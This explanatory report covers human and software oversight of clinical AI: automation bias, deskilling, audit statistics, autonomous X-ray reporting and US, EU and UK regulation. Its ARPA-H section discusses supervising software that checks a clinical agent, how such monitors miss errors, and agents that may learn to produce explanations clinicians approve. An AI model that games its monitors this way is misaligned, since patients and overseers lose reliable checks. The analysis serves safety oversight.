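Automation complacency is the tendency to check a usually reliable system less carefully than it needs. Suppose a doctor reviews 20 recommendations a day from software that makes one serious error in 200. She encounters an error about once every two working weeks. In between, every careful check confirms that the software was right, so on a busy day she may be tempted to save time by checking less carefully.

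Complacency can lead to automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or overlook something because the software did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice also misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so such training does not remove the problem.

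Clinicians can do better overall with AI. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, which randomised more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. But even when results improve on average, the software may still mislead clinicians in some cases, and a hospital that relies on human review needs to know how often that happens.

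### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied how 38 intensive-care physicians responded to AI dose recommendations in a simulated ward. The ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI's recommendation, and the physician could change their doses. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

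The researchers wrote all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two called for extreme underdoses or overdoses. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation.

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than any hospital would accept. If 1% were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, then out of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. As with a sepsis alarm, nearly all the interventions would be unnecessary, and some errors would still get through.

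The 83% is probably optimistic for ordinary practice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses may be easier to spot than subtler errors. They also told the physicians that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and put them under no time pressure. A doctor on a ward, using software that has been right for months, has less reason to suspect an error and less time to check for one.

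Explanations did not seem to help. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians, who looked at the AI screen 37% more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They did not look more at the explanations on that screen, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse, following a script, tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe recommendation go ahead.

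### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Relying on software may also weaken the skill people need to check it. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible polyps on the live video. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unassisted colonoscopies performed before and after endoscopists began to use AI regularly. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 colonoscopies (95% confidence interval 16 to 105, as reported by HMP Global Learning Network).

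The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Doctors might, for example, have kept the AI for patients they considered more likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among the rest. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that AI alone might not explain the fall.

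A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
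|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial cannot rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists also performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

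The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues tested endoscopists after taking the AI away, while those in the earlier study were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. This is reassuring about lasting skill, but doctors on duty when the software fails are in the same position as those in the earlier study, so a hospital that depends on them as a backup should measure how well they work without it.

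### When a better treatment looks like a mistake

Colonoscopists can send a polyp to the laboratory to learn whether the software was right, but a doctor reviewing a sepsis dose has no such test. The physicians in the simulation chose widely different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice, so there was no agreed answer to compare the recommendation with.

Reward-driven systems make human review harder because they are meant to improve on current practice, so they must sometimes disagree with doctors. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The recommendations may be better on average but wrong for a particular patient, and the reviewer sees only an unfamiliar dose.

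Suppose a policy disagrees with doctors in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and its choice is better in 60 of those and worse in 40, by similar amounts. The policy's benefit depends on how reviewers resolve those 100 disagreements.

| Reviewers' response to disagreement | Better choices used | Worse choices used | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject half at random | 30 | 20 | 10 |
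| Accept every one | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Reject 29% of the better and 83% of the worse | 43 | 7 | 36 |

Review adds value only if people reject the worse choices more often than the better ones. If they cannot tell the two apart, review only reduces the system's effect, whether good or bad. The last row uses the rejection rates from the simulation. These rates favour the reviewers because the unsafe doses were ones that most clinicians would consider inappropriate. The experiment therefore tested whether physicians recognise an obvious error, not whether they recognise an improvement.

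Some evidence suggests that doctors fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected its correct suggestions or asked it poor questions.

A more realistic job for the reviewing doctor is to check facts at the bedside, such as whether the blood pressure reading came from a loose cuff, whether the patient has a leaking heart valve, or whether the family has asked for treatment to stop. The doctor should not have to decide case by case whether an unusual dose is better for patients in general, because that question needs a randomised trial.

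### What an error-free audit proves

An audit asks how often a system is wrong across many cases. If each case has a probability $p$ of a serious error, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

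| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Upper bound | Errors per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | about 1,190 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | about 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

In Utah, a record of no serious errors in Doctronic's first 250 patients would still be compatible with about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000. Those later patients may already have the drug by the time a physician reviews their case. Software that makes one serious error in 200 cases has a 29% chance of making none in the first 250, and a 0.2% chance of making none in all 1,250. These are best-case figures for Doctronic, since physicians reviewing its results for the state raised safety concerns about 13 renewals.

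The bounds also assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice 83%, as in the simulation, the bound after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 1.4%. If they become complacent and notice only half, it rises to 2.4%.

Errors that cluster are a bigger problem. Doctronic may renew about 190 drugs, so 250 reviews average little more than one per drug. If five of those reviews involve one blood thinner and none finds an error, the upper bound on the error rate for that drug is still 45%. A sensible plan would set a minimum number of reviews for each high-risk group of drugs instead of counting all renewals together. It would also restart the count after a major software update, because the earlier reviews tested a different version.

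After the first 1,250 patients, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the software makes ten serious errors, there is a 60% chance that a 5% audit includes none of them. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026, an average of at most 67 a month. A 10% audit would cover about seven renewals a month, and at that pace it would take three years to review another 250.

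### Why agreement does not measure outcomes

The 91% agreement on renewals that TechTarget reports from Utah describes what physicians thought of the software's decisions, not what happened to the patients.

Software and the physician reviewing it can agree and both be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients asking for a prescription renewal have failing kidneys and nothing in the record shows it. If the software and a physician who sees the same record both approve everyone, their agreement is 100%, but 20 patients get a drug that may harm them. Better software might ask about symptoms, find signs of the problem and refer those 20, which would lower its agreement with the physician to 98%. Agreement can also be too high because the physician sees the software's answer first and looks for reasons to accept it. Reviewers should make their own decision before they see the software's.

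Measuring outcomes means tracking patients' hospital admissions, dangerous laboratory results and missed doses, and comparing these with the same outcomes in similar patients whose doctors renewed the drug. This takes many more patients than measuring agreement. A trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 1% to 1.5%. Agreement is still useful as an early check for plain mistakes.

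### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Radiology departments face the same choice on a larger scale. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider software that would report normal X-rays itself and pass the rest to a radiologist. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. British rules currently require a person to sign off each report, so hospitals there cannot yet use software this way.

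Developers can set such software to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, but its specificity then falls to between 28% and 67%. Suppose 400 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. At a sensitivity of 99%, the software wrongly reports 4 of them as normal and correctly reports 168 to 402 of the 600 normal ones. Radiologists read the rest, so they read 17% to 41% fewer X-rays, and 1% to 2.3% of the automatic reports are wrong.

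Today, radiology departments look for mistakes with discrepancy audits, which compare reports with a second opinion. Without a radiologist's report, there is nothing to compare. The patient also loses a reader who knows why the doctor ordered the image. A lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan even if his X-ray is normal. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm would replace the audits, because staff seldom report incidents involving medical devices.

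One proposal is for radiologists to re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. Suppose the software reports 40,000 X-rays a year as normal and 1% of those reports are wrong. If radiologists re-read 2,000 of them (5%), they would find about 20 errors, enough to estimate the error rate at between 0.6% and 1.5%. That would help the hospital decide whether to keep using the software, but about 380 other patients would still have a wrong report. To find more of them, the hospital could search its records for people who were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year of an automatic "normal" report.

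The re-reading should also be blind. A radiologist who knows that a batch of images comes from the software expects 99 in 100 to be normal and may become complacent. Mixing these images into the ordinary worklist avoids this. Nash and colleagues also warn that radiologists who see only abnormal and doubtful images may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. Mixing the images helps with this too.

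### Software that supervises software

Random re-reading still needs radiologists. ADVOCATE, the US programme to build agents that adjust heart-failure treatment, is funding software to do much of the checking. According to ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the aim is to move beyond the present arrangement, in which clinicians approve a model's output before it affects care. The supervising software will assess each output from the clinical agent and either let it proceed or send it to a clinician. It can also put the agent into a safe mode if the agent's reasoning deteriorates.

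According to ARPA-H, Stanford University's planned supervisor has three stages: an outlier filter, a rule-based screen, and an auditing agent that researches the case and gives its reasons claim by claim. Each stage uses more computing power than the one before.

Suppose the agent treating the woman on spironolactone uses her old potassium result of 4.3 and proposes a higher dose, which her latest result rules out. The outlier filter may not flag the increase, because it is an ordinary one. The rules will allow it if they use the same old value. The auditing agent could check the claim "latest potassium is 4.3" against the record, find the newer result and alert a clinician.

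That works only if the case reaches the auditing agent and the agent searches the record itself. ARPA-H's short description does not specify whether every case goes through all three stages. If the auditing agent sees only cases that an earlier stage has flagged, it will miss errors that look ordinary. Also sending it a random sample of unflagged cases would at least show how common such errors are.

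### Shared blind spots and false alarms

By the end of the programme's second year, ARPA-H wants the clinical agent to make serious errors less than 3% of the time and the supervisor to judge the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. A supervisor could meet the second target without catching any errors. If 30 of 1,000 actions were serious errors, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time. The January solicitation sets no separate targets for missed errors and false alarms, which are the numbers a hospital would need.

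Suppose an agent makes 30 serious errors in every 1,000 actions, and the supervising software catches 95% of them and approves 95% of sound actions. The software would send clinicians about 77 of the 1,000 actions, including 28 or 29 of the errors, and miss one or two errors. This assumes that it is equally likely to catch any error. If half of the errors came from facts missing from the record, such as a specialist's advice to stop a drug, the software would probably miss those. About 16 errors per 1,000 actions would then get through, roughly ten times as many.

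ARPA-H requires the two kinds of agent to be developed and trained separately, partly to discourage the supervisor from simply agreeing with the agent it checks. This should help, but separate teams can still build systems with the same weaknesses. Both kinds of agent will use records from the same health systems, and both will start from existing foundation models because ARPA-H does not fund teams to build one from scratch. Both will also learn from clinicians' feedback. If clinicians tend to approve confident explanations, each system may learn to produce them or to accept them.

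### Who checks the supervisor

In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, who manages the programme, said that the supervising software would be the harder part to build. ARPA-H acknowledges that there is not yet a clear way to ensure that clinical agents work safely at scale. In the same article, the head of the American Medical Association warned that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

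The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently, beginning with synthetic patients. Later, health systems will randomly assign real patients to the agents or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, deaths and serious adverse events. Those trials can show whether each system as a whole helps patients, but they will provide less evidence about the supervisor alone, because a good result could mean that the clinical agent made few errors for it to catch.

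Testers can measure how often the supervising software detects errors by planting known errors in a copy of the system that isn't used to treat patients. If the software catches 95 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 89% to 98%. But testers can plant only the errors they think of, so clinicians also need to review a random sample of the actions the software approved, as radiologists would re-read a sample of X-rays reported as normal. Adding a second supervising program would not remove this need, because it could miss the same errors.

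### Which work automation removes and which it moves

Oversight is unscalable when it takes more time than people have. Challen and colleagues gave the example of an insulin pump that needs a detailed record of every meal. Today's automated pumps make most dosing decisions, but wearers still have to enter their meals. Doctronic's patients likewise do some of the checking when they photograph their pill bottles and answer questions about side effects.

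With supervising software, clinicians review fewer but harder cases instead of giving many quick approvals. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states a preference for more automation in both the clinical agent and the supervisor. The time saved depends heavily on how often the supervisor raises false alarms. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions a week, 300 of which are serious errors. If a clinician needs five minutes to approve each action, approvals take 833 hours a week. If a supervisor catches 95% of the serious errors, clinicians review only the cases it refers, at 20 minutes each, and a random 5% of the rest, at five minutes each.

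| Share of sound actions that raise a false alarm | Cases referred each week | Clinicians' hours each week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 770 | 295 |
| 15% | 1,740 | 614 |
| 25% | 2,710 | 934 |

At 5%, the supervisor saves almost two-thirds of the clinicians' time. At 25%, it takes up more of their time than approving every action themselves would, and nine in ten of the cases it refers are false alarms. Hospital staff have learned to click past alerts in these conditions.

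## Who is responsible for monitoring: regulators, makers and hospitals

Re-reading X-rays, keeping control charts and reviewing an agent's decisions all take staff time. In the United States, who is responsible for this work depends first on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. If it does, the maker has continuing duties to the FDA after release; otherwise, the hospital may be the only organisation that checks it.

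### The legal boundary

Congress drew the boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision support falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern of readings from a sensor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a published guideline.
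- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the software is not meant to be the main reason for a decision.

An alert that recommends a lower dose for a patient with failing kidneys can meet all four conditions if it shows the doctor the laboratory result and the dosing table behind the advice. Chest X-ray software can't meet them because it analyses images, nor can an insulin pump's algorithm, because it analyses sensor readings. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so it also excludes software that advises patients directly, like the chatbot in Utah's prescription pilot.

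Independent review is the hardest requirement for trained models to meet, because a doctor can check a dosing table in seconds but can't check the calculation in a large set of decision trees. The FDA also considers urgency, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to examine the basis for an alarm. Its 2022 guidance gave sepsis alarms as an example of a device. Yet hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model since 2018, and in 2026 Bayesian Health still described its product as the first continuous sepsis monitor to be cleared. In practice, whether software is regulated as a device depends on what the FDA enforces as well as on the statute.

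The FDA moved that boundary in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software could count as a device solely because it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes.

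The change is sensible when a patient is severely allergic to a drug and the only reasonable advice is to stop it. It is harder to apply when doctors disagree. For the man on heparin whose aPTT is 52 seconds, Downstate's table recommends a higher infusion rate, while the Empendium table recommends no change. Software that recommended only the increase would leave out the other published option. The maker first decides whether the increase is the only appropriate answer, and the FDA may never review that decision because the maker would not have to submit an application.

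If software falls outside the definition, the device rules do not require its maker or the hospital to report injuries or malfunctions to the FDA. The thyroid reminder at Brigham and Women's would probably fall outside it today, so nobody would have to report a failure like the one that lasted 39 months.

### What adverse-event reports miss

The maker of an authorised device must report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning of it. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. They may choose whether to report a malfunction that injured nobody.

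These reporting rules suit a pump that stops working, because someone can see the fault and connect it with a patient. Suppose a sepsis alarm's sensitivity slips from 80% to 70%. Among 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis, it now misses 9 cases instead of 6. The alarm has always missed some cases, so none of the nine looks like a malfunction. Someone would notice the extra three only by counting all the cases, which the rules do not require.

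*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's adverse-event reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products, and the researchers concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing whether AI devices were safe and effective. A device may have no reports because it works well or because nobody has connected its errors with harm.

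In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. A recall can be a software correction, so it does not always take a product off the market. The early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. A slow decline in performance is less likely to cause a recall, for the same reason that it seldom produces a report.

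The FDA has mostly encouraged makers to look for such declines. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that one group commenting on the agency's 2025 draft guidance for AI devices objected that it "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after release. In September 2025 the agency asked what practical methods could measure performance in real use and what should trigger a reassessment (Crowell & Moring, 2025).

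Among the more than 100 responses, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules, MedTech Dive reports. The companies mainly argue that makers already have to run a quality management system, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Such a system can include drift monitoring, but whether it catches a decline in performance depends on what the maker decides to measure.

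### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Products built on language models are even harder to regulate under these rules, because they accept almost any question and can answer the same one in different ways. On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on how to regulate them. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions. The paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change policy. It leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

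The paper would rate risk on one scale for how independently the software acts and another for how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. The least independent software gives information, such as a score for future heart disease, without directing anyone to act. Software at the next level tells someone what to do, followed by software that acts under a clinician's supervision and software that acts alone.

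Software that only gives information can still be risky. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays FDA examples in which suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk and telling a patient how to adjust background insulin is high risk. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

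A chatbot can also move up the scale during a conversation. It might begin by explaining the causes of chest pain and end by telling the patient to stay at home. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not stop that from being an instruction. The agency is considering how to assess realistic conversations from start to finish. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as an error.

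The FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment of these products before release, inspired by the way doctors qualify without being examined on every case they might meet. Nobody can test a chatbot on every sentence a patient might type. The maker would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just on the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten areas, including whether the software recognises an emergency, whether a user can persuade it to abandon its intended role, and whether its answers remain sound when someone rewords the question.

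The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could test the product on past records, run it in shadow mode, use actors playing patients, have clinicians review real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence.

One weakness of the comparison with doctors is that a company can replace a language model overnight, while a doctor's knowledge changes little in the month after an examination. Lenz (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*. She argues that benchmarks and clinical confirmation are essentially the checks that device makers already perform, and that the paper she criticizes never explains how a maker should specify what a product with such varied outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, it is unclear what would count as passing.

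### Less testing before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most important question for monitoring is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product before release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The paper describes three ways the FDA could do this.

| Method | Well suited to finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original benchmarks | A new version that does worse on the test cases | A change in patients or in a hospital's data |
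| Have clinicians review a sample of real cases | Mistakes visible in the record | Rare errors, and facts missing from the record |
| Monitor for drift | Changes in inputs or performance | Faults present from the first day |

The agency also asks whether supervising software could do some of the monitoring. None of the three methods necessarily shows whether patients' health improved, regardless of who does the monitoring.

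Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours trading study before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release measures one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring also costs less before the product earns any money. The consultancy's clients would benefit from that lower early cost, but the point about unpredicted failures is sound, as Mayo's problem with very large scans showed.

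A fault can harm patients until someone detects it. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 patients a month and makes a serious error in 1% of cases, twice the rate its maker expected, and clinicians review 5% of cases. After six months, about 60 patients would have been affected, but clinicians would have found only about 3 errors. They would have expected 1.5, and chance could easily explain the difference.

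The FDA would also need to be able to enforce the monitoring. If a maker could stop without penalty, the agency would have given up evidence before release in return for monitoring it could not require. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring after release may require new legal powers, and notes that the agency's device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. According to an analysis from Mondaq (2026), the whole approach would almost certainly need changes to the statute.

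### When another company changes the model

The paper also does not use the FDA's older distinction between "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms, according to Mondaq's analysis. That distinction fits language-model products poorly, because they can change without being retrained by their makers. Many makers build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. If that company replaces the model, the maker's tool may give different advice the next day.

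According to Arnold & Porter, a maker's options for handling a change range from recording it in its own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before it takes effect. A predetermined change control plan could cover some expected updates. The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes they did not initiate.

Innolitics suggests running the same test every night. This would quickly reveal a large change, but it could miss a dangerous change that affects few patients. If an update causes errors in 1 patient in 200, a random test set of 500 cases would contain two or three such patients on average, with an 8% chance of containing none. Makers therefore need test sets that deliberately include rare, dangerous cases, and contracts that require the supplier to announce updates.

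The paper suggests a voluntary "master file" in which a model's developer would confidentially give the FDA details such as the source of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications but would still have to prove that their own products work. Developers may not take part because, in the paper's words, they have "limited incentive to disclose".

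### What the commenters disagree about

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for the products' safety and performance. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want it to be technology companies, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

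The maker has to monitor the model across its customers, because a hospital can't inspect or retrain it. Each hospital has to monitor the data it supplies and the way its staff use the output, because the maker may not know that a laboratory has renamed a test, or that nurses on one ward have stopped answering the alarm.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports using the two risk scales to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not as a new classification system. It warns that sharp category boundaries would lead makers to design around them instead of around the actual risk. It also wants products tested on specific tasks instead of for "competency", a term it says implies a general, human-like ability.

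The Chamber and the FDA also differ over software for patients. The FDA is considering whether such software carries more risk, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber objects to presuming that it does, and contrasts a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. That distinction is fair, but it concerns how much harm an error could do, while the FDA is concerned with whether anyone would notice the error.

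Some of these disagreements predate the paper. In January 2025, Al-Faruque's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's digital health centre, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

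### A shared system for tracking devices

The FDA is also paying ECRI, a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, to track how AI devices perform in US hospitals, under a contract announced on 3 December 2026 (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from a group of hospitals, publish the results on web dashboards and test selected devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals through March 2027. If data collection starts only then, a full year of results would not be ready before spring 2028.

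The dashboards could show how often each device was used, which adverse-event reports do not. Ten reported errors in 1,000 uses is a much higher rate than ten in a million.

The difficulty will be coverage. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, up from about 1,240, the figure the American Hospital Association cited when it answered the agency's 2025 request. Even if ECRI tracked 50 devices, that would be about 3%. Hospitals that volunteer may also be the ones that already monitor carefully, which could make devices appear to perform better than they do elsewhere. The contract also excludes decision support that is not legally a medical device.

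### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under European law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, even if a doctor can review its advice. Most such software needs certification by an independent body. Makers must actively collect performance data throughout a product's life. They must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and any statistically significant rise in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefit and risk.

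This duty to report trends is closer to a control chart than the US reporting rules are. But someone still has to recognise each incident, so the three extra missed cases of sepsis might never be counted.

The EU's AI Act will add to these duties. It treats AI medical devices that need independent certification as high-risk. Their makers must have a plan for monitoring performance, which they may combine with the monitoring already required under device law. Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee a system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it is dangerous, they must suspend its use and tell the maker.

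These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission separately proposed in December 2025 to leave most of the requirements for medical devices to device law, so the duties could change again before they start.

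In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require device makers to run a monitoring system and to report serious incidents and trends, much as in the EU. The government set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

England's National Health Service has safety standards for health software that also cover some software that is not a medical device. The maker and the organisation that introduces the software must each keep a log of hazards and appoint a clinician to oversee its safety. A hospital that followed such a standard could list "drug codes may change" as a hazard for its reminders and assign someone to check for changes. American device law would not require anyone to do this for the amiodarone rule.

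### Liability when software gets worse

A harmed patient may be able to sue even if no one filed a report. In the United States, the outcome depends partly on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest review, premarket approval, blocks many state-law claims against a maker over a device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an earlier product.

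More than 96% of AI devices were cleared through the 510(k) route, according to the hospital association's figures in the trade magazine 24x7. Their makers therefore generally can't rely on clearance to protect them from liability. Neither ruling settles how a court would divide the blame among a maker, a hospital that never checked the software and a doctor who accepted its advice.

European law is more explicit about software that changes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A maker can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update, if the update was under its control. A maker of a continuously learning system can't escape liability merely by showing that the fault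 developed after the sale.

### What hospitals can do themselves

Some faults are visible only from inside the hospital. RAPS reports that Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo argued at the FDA's advisory committee on generative AI that local governance probably matters more than national governance, because "value sets are often local". The two heparin tables with different target ranges are an example.

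Many hospitals do not do this work, including about four in ten in the 2024 national sample. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. These figures could include tests done before a model was introduced, so they do not show how many hospitals keep checking.

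Cost is one likely reason. The work of monitoring depends mostly on how many models a hospital runs, not on how many patients it treats. If each model takes an analyst one day a month, twenty models need roughly one full-time analyst, who might cost $150,000 a year. That is $3.75 per admission in a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year and $75 in one with 2,000.

The small hospital would also learn less from what it spends. A hospital needs about 137 cases of sepsis to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in a sepsis alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If 3% of patients have sepsis, the large hospital sees that many cases in six weeks, while the small one takes more than two years.

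Twenty small hospitals that pooled their results would also have enough cases in six weeks, which is a strong argument for monitoring the model itself jointly. But if one hospital's laboratory feed breaks, its errors would barely affect the pooled result, so each hospital still needs simple local checks, such as daily counts of missing inputs and alerts. These checks cost far less than a full evaluation and do not require outcome data. A small hospital could reasonably run them itself and leave measuring accuracy to a shared programme or the maker, provided that outsiders can check the maker's figures.

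Someone also needs the power to act on what monitoring finds. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, urges hospitals to decide who has that power before they introduce a tool, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Different people may need to decide whether to override one recommendation, whether to suspend the software across a unit and when it is safe to restart. If the only person who can suspend a sepsis alarm works office hours, a fault that nurses notice on Friday night could continue until Monday.
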